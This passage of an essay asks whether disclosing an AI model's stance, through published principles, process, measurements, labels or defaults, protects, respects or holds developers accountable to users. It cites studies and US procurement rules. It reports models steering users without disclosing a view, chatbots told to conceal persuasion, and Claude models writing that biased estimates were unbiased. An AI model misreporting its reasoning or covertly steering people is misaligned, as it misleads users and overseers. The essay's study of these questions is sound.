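The last reason is that disclosure lets outsiders hold the developer accountable. A journalist, a disability rights group or a medical association can compare what the developer promised with what its model does, and complain on behalf of people who never read the disclosure. This can help a patient whose doctor consults the model, even though the patient has no access to the disclosure and may not know that the doctor used a model.

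Suppose the developer publishes 80 pages about its model and no user opens them. The disclosure then doesn't help users defend themselves. The developer still shows them some respect by acting on a rule it was willing to state publicly, but not much, because it left the explanation where users won't look. Accountability is least affected because it needs only a few diligent readers.

Disclosure may help even when the public is poorly qualified to judge. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that answering to such a public still does good, because someone who expects questions has to decide before acting "what he shall say if called to account for his actions". The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar effect on politicians, who drop open appeals to self-interest in front of an audience and later find it awkward to abandon the principles they used instead.

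The evidence for this effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Daniel Naurin on industry lobbyists in the European Union, who argued from self-interest more in public than in private. Nina Eliasoph found a similar pattern among activists, who talked about justice in private and about themselves in public. Publicity may therefore discipline a developer less than Mill hoped. If the developer is sure that nobody will read the 80 pages, it has no questions to prepare for, and only the thin form of respect remains.

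### Four things a developer can disclose

A developer that promises transparency could be promising to disclose any of four things: the written principles for its model, the process that produced them, measurements of how the model behaves, or the stance behind a particular answer.

Suppose a developer sincerely adopts and publishes this principle: "On contested moral questions, set out the main positions fairly and do not take a side." A woman whose father has motor neurone disease then asks the model what people think about assisted dying. The reply gives each side a paragraph, describing supporters as wanting choice and compassion and opponents as having religious concerns. It leaves out the disabled campaigners who fear that a right to die would become a pressure to die. Every sentence is accurate, and the reply arguably complies with the principle, which doesn't specify which positions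 are the main ones or how to describe them. The woman could have read the principle and still not noticed that the answer favoured supporters of assisted dying.

Rawls hoped to avoid this trouble by asking for principles that are definite and open to checking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls asked for too much. In wartime Britain people felt bound to "do their bit", although nobody could say exactly how much sacrifice that required, and Cohen thought a good-faith effort was enough. A developer might likewise say that a good-faith effort to be fair is enough. Rawls's defenders can reply that good faith suffices when the harm to people is small compared with the benefits, but that checking matters more as the harm grows, and the harm from a slanted answer to a dying man's daughter could be serious.

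*Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (Frazier, 2026) compares the AI company Anthropic's published principles with constitutional law. Abstract principles gain their meaning through application. Human courts interpret a legal constitution, but for a model the interpretation happens inside algorithms.

Publishing the process would help explain the slant. The daughter, or more likely a reporter, might learn that the developer asked raters which answer was "more comforting" and recruited few disabled people. But full publicity can make a process worse. James Madison believed that secrecy at the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 left members free to change their minds, because they had not committed themselves in public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bank advisers with careers to protect were less likely to voice dissent when their discussions were public. So there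 is a case for publishing the question raters were asked, how the developer chose them and the rule for counting their answers, while keeping the working discussions private. The developer should probably withhold raters' names too. Jeremy Bentham favoured the secret ballot where openness would expose voters to pressure, and a hospice nurse whose employer could look up their rankings would face such pressure.

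Measurements could reveal what the principles and the process do not. If the developer asked its model the question a thousand times and reported that the disability objection appeared in a third of the replies, outsiders would have something definite to criticise. Fisher and colleagues call describing a whole model's bias "system transparency" and labelling a particular response as biased "output transparency". The daughter needs the label, because she can learn little about the reply she received from an average over a thousand. But labels are hard to produce. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues knew of no classifier built to detect political bias, and they warned that asking a model to examine its own answers might amplify its biases.

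### What US federal rules ask vendors to disclose

The US government has made disclosure part of its rules for buying AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that restricts federal agencies to buying language models whose developers follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

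In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) told agencies in December how to apply the order. They must request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that decides it needs more can also ask for the results and methods of bias tests, and for system prompts that govern how the model responds when information is open to individual interpretation. Assisted dying would be one such topic, so agencies may request the most revealing documents but don't have to.

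These rules are still in force, but agencies apply them differently. In May, the Department of Energy adopted a contract clause under which vendors test for viewpoint bias and give the government summary results on request (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2026). In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

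The General Services Administration, which also sets AI contract terms, has moved the other way. Its new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to ensure factual answers, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The budget office's memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

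The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see comes close to a publicity principle. But most of the documents that would reveal a stance go to the agency that buys the model, so a member of the public who asked a federal chatbot about end-of-life care might never see them. The rules therefore serve accountability more than respect or self-defence, and make the vendor accountable mainly to one powerful customer. Mill saw a similar danger in open voting, where a voter who was supposed to answer to the public might in practice answer to "some powerful individual". The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, so vendors know which slant this customer is most likely to look for.

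### Is transparency enough without authorisation?

Wider disclosure would not satisfy the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out the values it wants its model Claude to have. Abiri calls the document admirably transparent about the company's intentions, but argues that transparency is different from democratic authorisation. Publishing a text does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. A team in San Francisco decided on Claude's values, although Claude operates in dozens of countries.

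Abiri also worries that a company can be open about one model while the rules for another stay unknown. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, but Anthropic has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri's other worry is that a long and thoughtful document may make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

To show there was an alternative, Abiri cites an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. They invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI. The resulting public constitution overlapped by roughly 50% with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed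 less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri objects that the 2026 constitution mentions none of this.

The experiment is good evidence that public input is feasible and changes the result. The 50% figure, which Abiri describes as divergence, is harder to interpret, because two lists can differ when one includes a principle that the people who wrote the other would happily have accepted. The experiment also did not authorise anything, since the company and its partner chose whom to invite and the company remained free to ignore what the participants wrote. All the participants were American, so a patient in Leeds had no more say over the public constitution than over the corporate one.

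The best reply to Abiri is that authorisation depends on disclosure, even if disclosure falls well short of it. People cannot approve, reject or amend principles they have no way of discovering. Citizens do sometimes allow officials to act in secret, but the rule that permits the secrecy can still be disclosed. American agencies, for instance, may refuse to confirm that a requested document exists, but the public can know and debate the rule that lets them refuse. Abiri's own criticism also relies on disclosure, since he can object to how Anthropic ranks its own instructions above its users' because the company published the ranking.

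Abiri could accept this and still fear that people will mistake publication for consent. Frazier similarly cautions that published principles make a model's values more explicit but remain one company's judgment, without a public mandate. Both are right that users who know about a stance have still had no say in it.

A developer can narrow this gap by disclosing a rule before adopting it. The General Services Administration took two rounds of public comment on drafts of its clause, and the phrase "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared after several commenters objected to it. If a developer published a draft rule on assisted dying and answered objections before training the model on it, users would have a similar chance to influence the rule. They would still not have equal influence. Much of the criticism of the federal drafts came from industry, which can pay people to read them.

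## Does telling people about an AI's stance protect them from its influence?

According to the self-defence argument for disclosure, people who know about a slant will correct for it. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Most of the labels and warnings they tried did little to reduce a chatbot's influence, even when they changed what people thought of the chatbot. Two disclosures reduced the influence substantially, but neither is much like anything a developer would say about its own model.

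### How much models leave unsaid

Most users currently get no disclosure of an AI's stance. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six language models. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far to trust AI. Examples included whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing answers and made the model pick one, six times over. They treated the side it usually picked as its stance, which describes how the model behaves when it has to choose and which they avoid calling a belief.

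They then raised each question again in fresh conversations, using three framings. In the *advocacy* framing, the user asked for the strongest argument for one of the answers. In the *hypothetical* framing, the user said somebody had asked them the question, and that they leaned towards one answer and wanted help thinking it through. In the *advice* framing, the user faced the decision personally and leaned one way. The researchers ran every framing for both answers so they could compare a model's responses to users who leaned in opposite directions.

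Two further models scored each reply from -4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had picked. For each pair of replies, *own influence* is the average of the two replies' scores, and measures how far they favour the model's side regardless of who is asking. *Ask influence* is half the difference between those scores, and measures how far the replies follow the user.

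Suppose a model picks legalisation when forced to choose a position on assisted dying. Its reply scores +3 when the user favours legalisation and +1 when the user opposes it. Own influence is then 2 and ask influence is 1. The opponent wanted help with their own view but got a mild case for legalisation. A model that fully backed each user's view would score +4 and -4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

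In the advocacy framing, all six models came close to that second pattern, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no own influence, so each can argue either side when a user requests it. In the hypothetical framing, they followed the user less and differed widely from one another. The first three columns of figures in the table cover the 50 policy questions. The last column covers all topics and shows, among replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly, the share that stated a view as the model's own.

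| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies reaching no verdict | Critical replies stating a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly amplified whatever political view the user brought. Grok often overrode it. On student debt, all six of Grok's replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse both usually declined to reach a verdict, but when the researchers forced a choice on the same policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. A user who got a noncommittal answer from either would have no way to tell whether the model had a definite lean.

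The models also pushed least on policy. Every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard on the moral dilemmas. Pradhan and colleagues note that developers publish tests of political bias, but they found no comparable test for contested moral advice. Assisted dying is both a policy question and a moral one, so a model could pass a political test on the bill and still push one side hard when a daughter asks what she should say to her father.

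Across all topics, 31% of the hypothetical replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those never stated that the model had a view. Models criticised the positions of 46% of users who leaned against the model's side, but only 16% of those who leaned with it. Some of this criticism might be ordinary devil's advocacy, which would do users no harm, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

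The 85% figure covers quite different kinds of behaviour, though. The researchers counted a reply as disclosing only if it presented a view as the model's own, so Grok's blunt "No" counts as non-disclosure even though it clearly takes a side. Grok's users get no sign that they are reading one system's opinion and not a settled answer. Sonnet's reply about rent is closer to the slanted version of draft C. It promised to stress-test the view of a user who leaned towards "unacceptable", then edged towards "acceptable". A user who leaned the other way got much the same reply, which also edged towards "acceptable". The study also has limits common to studies of this kind. It used one English template per framing, tested single replies instead of long conversations, and had no human check on the models that did the scoring.

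An AI's stance can also affect answers that look factual. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' values shape the information they give on practical questions whose answers are hard to verify. When asked for rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that their answers were unbiased when they were not, while Qwen models explained how their values had biased their answers. A user who checked the Claude models' reasoning for bias would have been falsely reassured.

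Developers could probably disclose more than they do, perhaps even labels on individual replies, which have been hard to produce. Pradhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. On policy questions, Ministral follows the user's lean almost perfectly, yet a classifier still identified with 88% accuracy the side Ministral itself picks, against a baseline of 53%. The signal is present before the model produces its first word, so a developer might train the model to report it. The classifier may partly be detecting something broader than agreement, such as the general manner of an assistant, so a label based on it would need careful testing.

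### Does an undisclosed lean move anyone?

People need protection from a model's political lean only if it affects them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its measured position. But the whole effect came from models told to argue one side, which moved people over 10 points more than models without such instructions. The researchers detected no effect when the models conversed naturally, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

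This is reassuring about ordinary models and policy questions, at least over one conversation, but less so about moral advice, where models push harder. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), the advice shifted people's moral judgments even though they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The researchers concluded that transparency is not enough. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. The advice did not sway some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

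Secretly training a model to put the case for legalisation more warmly falls between the two situations Aldahoul and colleagues tested. The slant is deliberate, as it was in the conversations that changed people's views, but much milder than an instruction to argue one side. It would be rash to assume that it has no effect, especially if people consult the model for years.

### Labels that only identify the machine

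The most common legal requirement is that people be told they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since 2 August 2026. This disclosure does almost nothing to protect people from persuasion.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the AI label changed the effect by only about a tenth of a point compared with no label. The researchers had picked issues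 on which few people hold firm views, so the label should have had a good chance of changing the effect.

A static message might be a special case, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies. It moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with a prominent card and a banner identifying it as AI. Of those shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it. Among those who saw no label, 98 to 99% knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and almost a third falsely remembered seeing a label.

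This is unsurprising, because disclosing that an answer comes from an AI is different from disclosing which way the AI leans. A patient who reads "This is an AI" above an answer about assisted dying learns nothing that would help them correct for that leaning.

### Warnings about bias

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning people about a chatbot's flattery reduces its influence on them. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat them as being in the right. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and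 well-being.

The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. They did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. The warnings also did not change how understood and cared for people felt, which may be how flattery works. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that such warnings offer "a false sense of protection".

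The gap between perception and influence is a little less stark than the paper's title suggests. The warning that mentioned harm lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's certainty of being right by 0.09, nearly the same amount, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The margins of error for both explicit warnings allow a reduction in certainty of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. So the warnings may have given modest protection, but the study rules out that they worked well. It also had no chatbot that refrained from flattery, so it can't show how much of the flattery's effect survived the warning.

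Labels on individual recommendations did no better in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book with help from a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people in advance and put a "Sponsored" label on every promoted title, the figure fell to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

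Shoppers in this study had little reason to resist, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and a sponsored novel was as likely to be good as any other. Shoppers may have noticed the label and reasonably not cared. Someone deciding what to think about assisted dying has more at stake than someone choosing a book.

The same experiment suggests that a developer who hides a slant loses some influence, but users are much less likely to notice the slant. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion, its success rate fell to 40.7%, still well above the search engine's. Participants also became much worse at spotting what it was promoting. The researchers scored each person by the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9% for open persuasion and 9.5% for hidden persuasion.

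Warnings also failed with software that suggests how to finish a sentence. In two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a biased assistant, and their attitudes drifted towards its position. The team warned some people about the bias beforehand and informed others afterwards, but Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

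*Reactive Writers* (2026), an observational study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests why. In its account, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they saw. Suspicion would not have helped the woman whose father has motor neurone disease either, because the slant in the answer she got came from leaving out the disability objection. A warning to doubt what they read gives people little help in thinking of what was left out.

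People may also be sceptical of an AI already and not realise that it still influences them. In the experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often swayed participants who had marked them as unhelpful. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it so. If people already think they are ignoring the AI, telling them to trust it less is unlikely to change much.

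In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot to discuss obscure political topics and divide up a city's budget. The biased chatbots swayed people in both parties. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average. About 54% of the people who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias for themselves, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not.

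This finding is weaker than it sounds because people can't be randomly assigned to notice bias, and the participants who noticed it may have been those with the most forceful chatbots. The groups were also small, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old. The conversations are more informative about how the bias worked. The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as public safety or fairness. This is again bias through selection, which people can recognise without knowing which missing considerations to add back.

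### The disclosures that did reduce influence

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest contrary evidence. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation while being persuasive and truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

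The stronger message cut persuasion by 28%, and the lighter one by 23%. Without any message, 34.4% of participants abandoned their view entirely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger message. Participants who saw the stronger message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. A general notice that AI systems may be biased and that people should not treat them as a definitive source had no detectable effect, which fits the failure of general warnings elsewhere.

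So people can resist a chatbot when they have a specific reason to. But the messages in this experiment were modelled on political attacks, and they worked by telling people that the chatbot sided with their opponents. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Both groups talked to the same model, and the message weakened persuasion in both, so the resistance doesn't seem to depend on whether the model really has that lean.

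The chatbot was presenting mainstream economic findings, so the message left more people holding a view that most economists think is mistaken. A campaigner on assisted dying could use the same method to make patients distrust accurate information about pain relief. The secretive developer used this risk as its excuse for saying nothing, and the experiment gives that excuse some support. A developer that stated its own lean in neutral language, without photographs, might well do less damage, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test such a statement.

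Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal. For these participants, the shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues, and people argued back more.

This is the best evidence that disclosure can help people defend themselves, and it suggests that the content of the disclosure matters much more than its prominence. But the card revealed several things at once, including that the chatbot had orders to hide what it was doing, which would make anyone warier. A developer that openly trains its model to favour legalisation has nothing so damning to reveal, so its notice might have a weaker effect. Repeated exposure might weaken the effect further, as Rauchfleisch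 and Jungherr acknowledge.

How much people should resist the chatbot's influence is also unclear. The chatbot had instructions to argue from facts and evidence, so some of what it told people was presumably worth knowing. An ideal disclosure would lead people to discount the slant but keep the information. Halving the chatbot's effect might be too much or too little, and neither experiment measured whether people became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

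### Older evidence from nudges and conflicted advisers

Similar findings predate chatbots. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) studied advance directives, the documents in which people record what treatment they want if they become too ill to say. They gave people a hypothetical form with one option already selected and told them about this either before they filled it in or afterwards, when they could still revise their choices. The pre-selected option still influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

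Evidence that nudges still work after disclosure suggests that people are harder to protect by telling them, but it also weakens an argument for secrecy. Loewenstein and colleagues quote the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thought that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If a nudge works when disclosed, a developer that mentions hospice care first for good reasons does not need to hide that it does so. The same evidence makes Kant's publicity test easier to pass than it looked. If many users would not discount slanted answers even when told of the slant, the secretive developer could publish a vague notice and keep most of the slant's effect.

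Research on conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure may also change how advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people do not discount biased advice as much as they should even when the adviser discloses a conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. After disclosing, advisers feel morally entitled to exaggerate, and they have a strategic reason to do so if they expect clients to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that this sense of entitlement and strategic exaggeration can each lead to more biased advice.

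Experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the dispute and note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may soften disclosure's perverse effects outside the laboratory. They doubt many of the favourable results because disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. That criticism applies fairly well to the card that quoted a chatbot's order to conceal its goal. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

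Disclosing a model's stance might make the people who train it feel free to exaggerate that stance, though the model itself presumably feels no such licence. A team that has published the sentence "our model tends to favour legalisation" could find it easier to approve a stronger tilt in the next update, reasoning that users know what to expect. Pradhan and colleagues' results at least show that disclosure and restraint need not go together, since in every model that disclosed at all, the replies that disclosed a view pushed harder on average than those that didn't. The most likely explanation is harmless: a reply with a stronger opinion is more likely to present it as an opinion. Even so, a developer could not cite its disclosures as evidence that its model steers people less.

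### Which reasons for disclosure survive

This badly weakens the self-defence argument, especially for the notices that are easiest to provide, such as an AI label or a line about possible bias. A developer that gives one of these notices cannot fairly respond to a complaint about a slanted answer by saying it warned the user, because it has good reason to think that such warnings don't work. Fixing the answer would do more for the user. The argument still has some force when the disclosure names the direction of the lean and the instructions behind it, though users will probably correct for the lean only roughly.

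Telling people about a model's lean respects them as reasoners even if they don't resist it. Someone who learns of the lean, thinks it over and is persuaded anyway has not had it hidden from them. The experiments also suggest that people use such information, though not in the way the designers of warnings hoped. People who read Ibrahim and colleagues' explicit warnings were less inclined to go back to the chatbot. In the shopping experiment, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and they chose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting. In the groups where it had actively persuaded people, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Those who changed their minds were a small minority, but they evidently cared how they had come to want the book. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the labels all along,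 so people can see a label and still not learn what they would want to know.

The case for accountability is the strongest, and it has some direct support. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign behind it more harshly and favoured stronger penalties, whereas the AI label alone had no such effect. Accountability also needs only somebody outside the developer to keep checking the model after the disclosure in case the slant grows, so users don't each have to out-argue a machine. Outsiders can do this without much help from the developer, since Pradhan and colleagues measured the slant of the three closed models from their replies alone.

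## Is a default that people can change less of an imposition?

Learning about a model's lean is more useful to people who can do something about it. Suppose the developer makes draft C, the answer that sets out both cases on assisted dying, its model's default. A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. A user who finds draft C evasive can ask the model to argue one side, or write a standing instruction to do so. That user seems to have less to complain about than one who is stuck with draft C. How much less depends on how many people ever change the default, and on why the rest don't.

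### Why some default is unavoidable

A model has to respond somehow to a user who has given it no instructions. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, illustrated the general point with a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food to leave customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Few people would defend random order or deliberate fattening. If customers' choices depend on the order, there may be no prior choice for the director to copy, so the last option, which sounds the most respectful, may not be available.

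Sunstein and Thaler therefore recommend putting the food in the order that leaves people best off, while letting anyone skip the salad and take the dessert. They think this preserves liberty because it blocks no choices and, in its mildest forms, takes almost no effort to refuse. They add that the chance to refuse makes a confused or badly motivated plan less dangerous. This reason is close to Popper's because it doesn't depend on the planner being right.

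Sunstein and Thaler point out that requiring people to choose for themselves is also an imposition by the planner, and that some people would rather not choose. A developer could have its model ask every user, before its first answer on assisted dying, whether they want a balanced account or the case for one side. A daughter who has just heard her father's diagnosis might not welcome the question. The question's wording would also affect the answers. People are far more likely to agree to a risky operation when they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead, and this difference in wording affects doctors too.

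The argument works better for pensions than for assisted dying. Sunstein and Thaler want planners to choose defaults by weighing costs and benefits to the people affected. In a footnote, they concede that evidence will not settle some questions, such as whether a young unmarried woman chooses well in having an abortion, because people disagree about the values involved. A developer can't use their method to pick a default on questions like that. The opt-out then matters more, because it is the main protection for users whose values the developer has misjudged.

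### How strongly defaults stick

The classic evidence comes from retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its savings plan in April 1998. Employees had to sign up before the change, but afterwards the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they said otherwise. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% took part without automatic enrolment and 86% with it. The company had also begun letting people join sooner, but a comparison of other employees suggested this made little difference.

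Automatic enrolment brought in people who would never have got round to signing up, which few would object to, but it also affected people who would have signed up anyway. Under the new system, 76% of participants saved exactly 3%, the default rate, compared with 11% of participants at the same stage who had enrolled themselves. Madrian and Shea's figures imply that about 12% of the new employees were saving at the default rate when they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

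The effect of a default fades slowly. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or for Worse*, found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had the default savings rate and the default fund after three years. On average, higher participation raised savings by about as much as the low default rate reduced them. People who would otherwise have saved nothing gained, so some others presumably saved less than they would have without the default.

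Car insurance allows a rough estimate of how many people keep whichever default they are given. Sunstein and Thaler describe a natural experiment in which New Jersey's default was a cheaper policy with no right to sue, and drivers could pay more to add that right. Pennsylvania did the reverse. About 20% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, against 75% in Pennsylvania. If drivers in the two states wanted much the same things, about 20% would have had the right under either system and 25% would have gone without it. The remaining 55% would have kept whichever default their state set.

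Defaults have a large effect on organ donation too. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 12% of people in Germany, where donors had to opt in, had consented to donate. In Austria, where people were presumed to consent unless they opted out, the figure was 99.98%. Countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern also appeared in an online experiment, where 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, though the effect varied a good deal between studies.

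### Is the freedom only nominal?

Critics of Sunstein and Thaler see figures like these as evidence that the freedom to opt out is mostly theoretical. An essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's principle that people passively accept whatever description of a choice they are given. It also warns that once automatic enrolment seems normal, compulsory saving can start to look like a reasonable compromise, much as bans on smoking in aeroplanes prepared the way for bans in bars.

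Sunstein and Thaler know that people rarely opt out, since their proposals rely on it. *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, a blog post from the time of their book *Nudge*, calls many of those proposals "one-click paternalism" because refusing them takes so little effort. The heuristic is people's habit of going along with whatever is pre-selected. If opting out is easy enough to guarantee freedom, and planners can still count on people not doing it, then something other than effort must be holding people back.

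Madrian and Shea suggest that people keep the default partly out of inertia and partly because many employees take it as investment advice from the company. Some people also stay because the default suits them, and they have no complaint. The advice explanation is more troubling when the default concerns a moral question, because users may take an AI's default answer as expert guidance. An employer may well know more about pensions than a new recruit, but there is little reason to think that an AI company knows more than its users about whether it is wrong to hasten a death.

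Defaults may also most affect people with the least energy to spare. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* suggests that defaults influence low-income employees more strongly, partly because these employees find it psychologically harder to make an active decision. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, this helped the lowest-paid group, whose participation rose from 13% to 80%. If the default were badly chosen, the same people would bear most of the harm. Someone nursing a dying parent is similarly susceptible to defaults, whatever their income.

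How far this applies to AI assistants depends on how many people change the settings or write custom instructions. The companies that run the assistants can count these people and could publish the figures. A low figure alone would be hard to interpret, because some users may be content with the default and others may never have found the setting. Randomly assigning different defaults to users would be more informative. If 70% of users got balanced answers when those were the default, and 30% did when they had to ask for them, the default would determine whether about 40% of users got balanced answers.

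People may be less likely to keep AI defaults than pension defaults. Changing a pension takes a form or a phone call, whereas a chatbot user can ask for the other side's case in one sentence, and the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested nearly always supplied it. But users can't ask for an objection they have never heard of.

### When a changeable default weakens a complaint

A default can remain in place without wronging anyone. Someone who knows they can easily change how the model approaches assisted dying, and chooses not to, has little ground for calling the default an imposition, because they had control over it. The complaint is stronger when people lack that control.

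Users can control a default only if they know it exists. An employee who is saving 3% can presumably see the deduction on a pay slip. A slanted answer from an AI leaves no such trace, so users' control over the AI's defaults depends heavily on disclosure to them as well as to outside critics.

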